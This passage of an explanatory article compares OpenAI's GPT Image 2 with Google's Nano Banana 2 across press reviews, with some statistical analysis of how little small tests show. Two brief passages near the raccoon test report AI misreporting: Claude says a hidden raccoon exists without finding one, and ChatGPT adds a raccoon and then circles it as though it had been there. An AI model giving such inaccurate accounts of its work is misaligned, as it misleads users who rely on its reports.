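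They also disagree about whether unrequested additions are a fault. GPT Image 2 won Caswell's pocket-watch round partly because it added small diagrams of each floor that her prompt hadn't requested, though she wrote that Nano Banana 2 had covered every spatial instruction in it. Ticong would probably have scored that round differently, since she marked GPT Image 2 down for similar extras on the web page.

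Even a single reviewer can judge unrequested additions differently. In April, Schwartz asked both models to put a photograph of AirPods, Apple's wireless earphones, in an attractive real-world setting. He praised ChatGPT for placing an iPhone beside them but criticised Gemini for putting unrelated earphone cases in the background, though the prompt mentioned neither. His preference makes sense for an advertisement, but he was judging marketing more than how well the models followed instructions.

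GPT Image 2 also left out details from prompts. When Caswell asked for a drop of mercury hitting black marble, with the reflection of a window, it omitted the reflection. In her last round, she asked for a children's birthday party at which all the guests are dogs and a golden retriever in the corner is clearly the supervising parent. Nano Banana 2 set the retriever apart from the others, while GPT Image 2 "just made a generic dog party", in Caswell's words.

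### Which model looks more real?

Nano Banana 2 won six of the nine rounds for realistic photographs, but at least three of those wins had more to do with following the prompt than with realism. Two were the mercury and dog party rounds. Caswell even found GPT Image 2's mercury more believable as a photograph. The third was Ticong's café window, where she found both pictures convincing and chose the one that matched the description more closely.

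Two of the other results are better evidence for Google. Ticong thought Nano Banana 2 gave a pair of headphones more realistic texture and that GPT Image 2's version looked like a catalogue render. Caswell picked Nano Banana 2's image of a violinist's hands because it showed ten correct fingers in believable positions, but she didn't identify any mistake in GPT Image 2's hands and said the grip on the bow looked correct.

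Reviewers' general statements about realism are less consistent than their results. Decrypt's reviewer picked Nano Banana 2 as the winner of the realistic portrait round, then credited GPT Image 2 with realism in the closing verdict. The round-by-round result is safer to use because it refers to particular pictures. Schwartz wrote in April that ChatGPT's images felt more real, and in July that Nano Banana 2 had consistently impressed him with its realism. He edited existing photographs in the April test and made new pictures in the July one, which could explain the change.

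Arena's voters put GPT Image 2 first for photorealism at launch, and a handful of reviewers' photographs isn't enough to overturn that.

Reviewers agree more about GPT Image 2's finish. Decrypt's reviewer saw oversharpening when a prompt contained many requirements. Oversharpening exaggerates edges and texture, which can make skin, hair and fabric look harsh and draw attention to every part of the scene at once. GPT Image 2 is supposed to excel at long prompts, but a user who adds requirements to control the picture may get those details and a less natural image.

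Vargas thought the images from all three models he tried were too polished. When he asked for a tired office worker eating instant noodles at midnight, he found the rooms too carefully composed and the light too flattering. Meta's and Google's models did better than ChatGPT on street food in Manila, with plastic stools, wet pavement and motorcycles, but the street still looked too clean.

Vargas also noticed a warm yellow tint in the pictures from all three. Everypixel had reported in May that GPT Image 2 no longer had the tint of OpenAI's earlier models. Vargas's prompts included a café and a kitchen, where warm light is common, so the two accounts may be compatible.

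### Editing photographs

The editing results depend heavily on the reviewer. Schwartz gave GPT Image 2 three wins and a tie. When he asked for a studio portrait moved to a park at sunset, GPT Image 2 cast shadows that matched the trees and set the chair firmly on the path. Nano Banana 2 used richer orange light but smoothed the face and lit it too evenly. The models tied when he asked them to show a summer lawn in autumn.

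Schwartz also ran the only blind check in these press tests. He told a couple of friends that one of two pictures was real and the other altered, though both were altered, and they consistently took ChatGPT's for the real one. The result fits his own opinion, but he doesn't say how many pairs they saw. If two people each judged a single pair by guessing, both would choose ChatGPT's picture a quarter of the time.

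PhotoWorkout concluded instead that Google was better for editing photographs. Its strongest evidence is a test in which both models had to turn a picture of a white building into a pencil sketch. Nano Banana 2 made a clean architectural drawing, while GPT Image 2 returned an abstract shaded shape instead of the building.

Google's other win in that test is doubtful. Both models replaced the background of a portrait cleanly, and PhotoWorkout chose Nano Banana 2 mainly because its picture was about 1,500 pixels wide, while GPT Image 2's was 1,024. But PhotoWorkout had requested 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from OpenAI's API, which accepts much larger sizes, and then described that size as a limit of the model. Without that round, GPT Image 2 would have led the comparison 2–1.

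The other two edits were ties. Both models added a chocolate croissant, with suitable light and shadow, to a photograph of a coffee cup, and both turned a picture of an old camera into a watercolour. Nano Banana 2's croissant was more detailed, and its watercolour was warmer.

Each model won one of Ticong's two editing rounds. Nano Banana 2 turned a casual outdoor portrait into a more conventional business headshot, while GPT Image 2 used warmer light and an angled pose. When she moved a different person into a modern office, GPT Image 2 blended him into the room slightly better.

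GPT Image 2 ranks above Nano Banana Pro for everyday changes in the academic editing benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks don't include Nano Banana 2, so the press tests are among the few that compare it directly with GPT Image 2 on ordinary photographs. GPT Image 2 won five of the eight edits in which a reviewer chose a winner.

### A hidden raccoon and a full glass

Reviewers can judge the results of some prompts without relying on taste. On the day GPT Image 2 came out, Willison (2026) asked several models for a crowded picture in the style of *Where's Waldo?* with a hidden raccoon holding an amateur radio (*Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?*).

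| Model and setting | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's older gpt-image-1, in ChatGPT | Willison found no raccoon |
| Nano Banana 2, in the Gemini app | an obvious raccoon in an amateur-radio booth at the centre |
| Nano Banana Pro, in Google's AI Studio | an oversized raccoon in the middle, with a white border |
| GPT Image 2, default settings | Willison found no raccoon |
| GPT Image 2, high quality, 3,840 × 2,160 pixels | a raccoon at the bottom left, quite easy to spot |

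Willison called Nano Banana Pro's picture the worst and concluded that OpenAI had taken the lead from Google, "at least for the moment". His conclusion depends on the expensive run, because with the default settings GPT Image 2 apparently left out the one thing the prompt was about, which both Google models included. Willison changed the quality and the size together and made only one picture with each combination, so either setting, or luck, could explain the difference.

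The prompt is also hard to score. A good puzzle hides the raccoon, so a model that places it in plain view has only partly followed the request. If the viewer finds nothing, the raccoon may be missing or very well hidden. Willison asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help find the raccoon in the older OpenAI picture. Claude couldn't locate one but still answered that there was one, based on the text of an instruction card inside the picture.

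ChatGPT itself did worse when a reader on the forum Hacker News gave it one of the pictures in which Willison had found no raccoon and asked it to circle the animal in red. It returned the picture with a circle around a raccoon holding a radio. A comparison with the original showed that ChatGPT had added the raccoon, so an image editor that redraws parts of a picture can't be relied on to point out what was already there.

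Willison repeated the prompt on 30 June with a newer Nano Banana model. He liked the result better than Google's April pictures, although the model misspelled "Forest Festival" in two different ways.

OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many AI models, has a gallery with a simpler test, which asks for a glass of white wine filled to the brim. Only the gallery's two GPT Image 2 entries got this right. Most photographs show wine glasses partly full, so a model that copies their usual appearance will fail. The test is more reliable than searching an image for a raccoon because viewers can check the wine level at a glance.

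That result still comes from only one prompt. Nano Banana Pro did better than GPT Image 2 across GenOlympiad's whole group of instructions that defy common sense, although Hu and colleagues had picked prompts that were hard for GPT Image 2.

### How much a few prompts can show

Taken together, the 34 rounds give a surprisingly ordinary result. If a tie counts as half a win, GPT Image 2's share is

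(17 + 5/2) / 34 ≈ 57%

Artificial Analysis's scores implied the same share against Nano Banana 2 in September. The match is partly luck, because the margin of error on 34 rounds is about 15 percentage points. The reviewers' results are consistent with both an even contest and the 66% that Arena's scores implied in June.

A single review is much weaker evidence. Suppose that GPT Image 2 really wins 57% of rounds against Nano Banana 2, and that no round is a tie. The chance that it would lose at least four of six, as it did in Ticong's test, is

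15 × 0.57² × 0.43⁴ + 6 × 0.57 × 0.43⁵ + 0.43⁶ ≈ 0.22

So even if OpenAI's model were slightly better, about a fifth of six-prompt reviews would favour Google this strongly. Caswell's 4–3 result is even weaker evidence, because changing one decision would reverse it.

The differences between task types are also uncertain. If the models were evenly matched on realistic photographs, Nano Banana 2 would still win at least six of eight decided rounds about 14% of the time. GPT Image 2's advantage in lettering is based on even fewer rounds, but it is more believable because Arena's category scores show a similar advantage.

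Most reviewers also show one picture per model for each prompt. PhotoWorkout says explicitly that it published the first picture each API returned. This prevents the reviewer from choosing a favourite, but it makes rare failures look important. If a model fails badly on one picture in ten, the chance of at least one bad failure in six prompts is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

The building missing from GPT Image 2's image could be a common problem with sketches or a rare accident. Five more attempts at the same prompt would have helped show which.

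Apart from Schwartz's friends, the judges in the press tests generally knew which company had made each picture. A reviewer who expects OpenAI to be better at text may look for good lettering in its pictures and forgive faults elsewhere. Reviewers can also change their standards after seeing the pictures. Caswell gave GPT Image 2 the round for a farmers' market on Mars, saying the prompt had asked for "many small characters and props", but the prompt she published doesn't contain those words.

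App settings can also make these comparisons uneven. The Tom's Guide and eWeek reviews don't specify whether thinking mode was on, and neither do Schwartz's two tests or Vargas's. The personal blog post *chatgpt images2 vs nanoBanana2* compared ChatGPT without web search to Gemini with it. Its author used a free ChatGPT account and learned only afterwards that thinking mode required a paid one, while Gemini offered search and reasoning for free.

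PhotoWorkout clearly stated its API settings, including high quality, but mistakenly attributed GPT Image 2's waits of 97 to 149 seconds to thinking mode. OpenAI's guide lists no thinking setting for the image model, and high-quality images take a long time to generate anyway. The site also credited "reasoning" for the good infographic and blamed it for the failed sketch, but ran no test that could separate the effect of reasoning from the model's ordinary behaviour.

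The products can also change without notice. Barlow pointed out in August that Google had announced no update to Nano Banana since February, so the Reddit complaints might reflect an unannounced change, or just higher expectations after people had used a better rival. His three-prompt comparison that summer included no pictures made with the same prompts in February, so it can't show whether Google's model had gotten worse.

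Later reviews cover newer models. TechRadar's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 is out*, from September, describes Images 2.0 as better than Nano Banana 2 but frustratingly slow. Decrypt ran a second comparison that month, with GPT Image 2.5 in place of GPT Image 2. In October, TechRadar's *I tested Google Gemini's new Nano Banana 2.1 image generator against ChatGPT* found the two surprisingly close, but by then OpenAI and Google had both replaced the models that reviewers compared in the spring.
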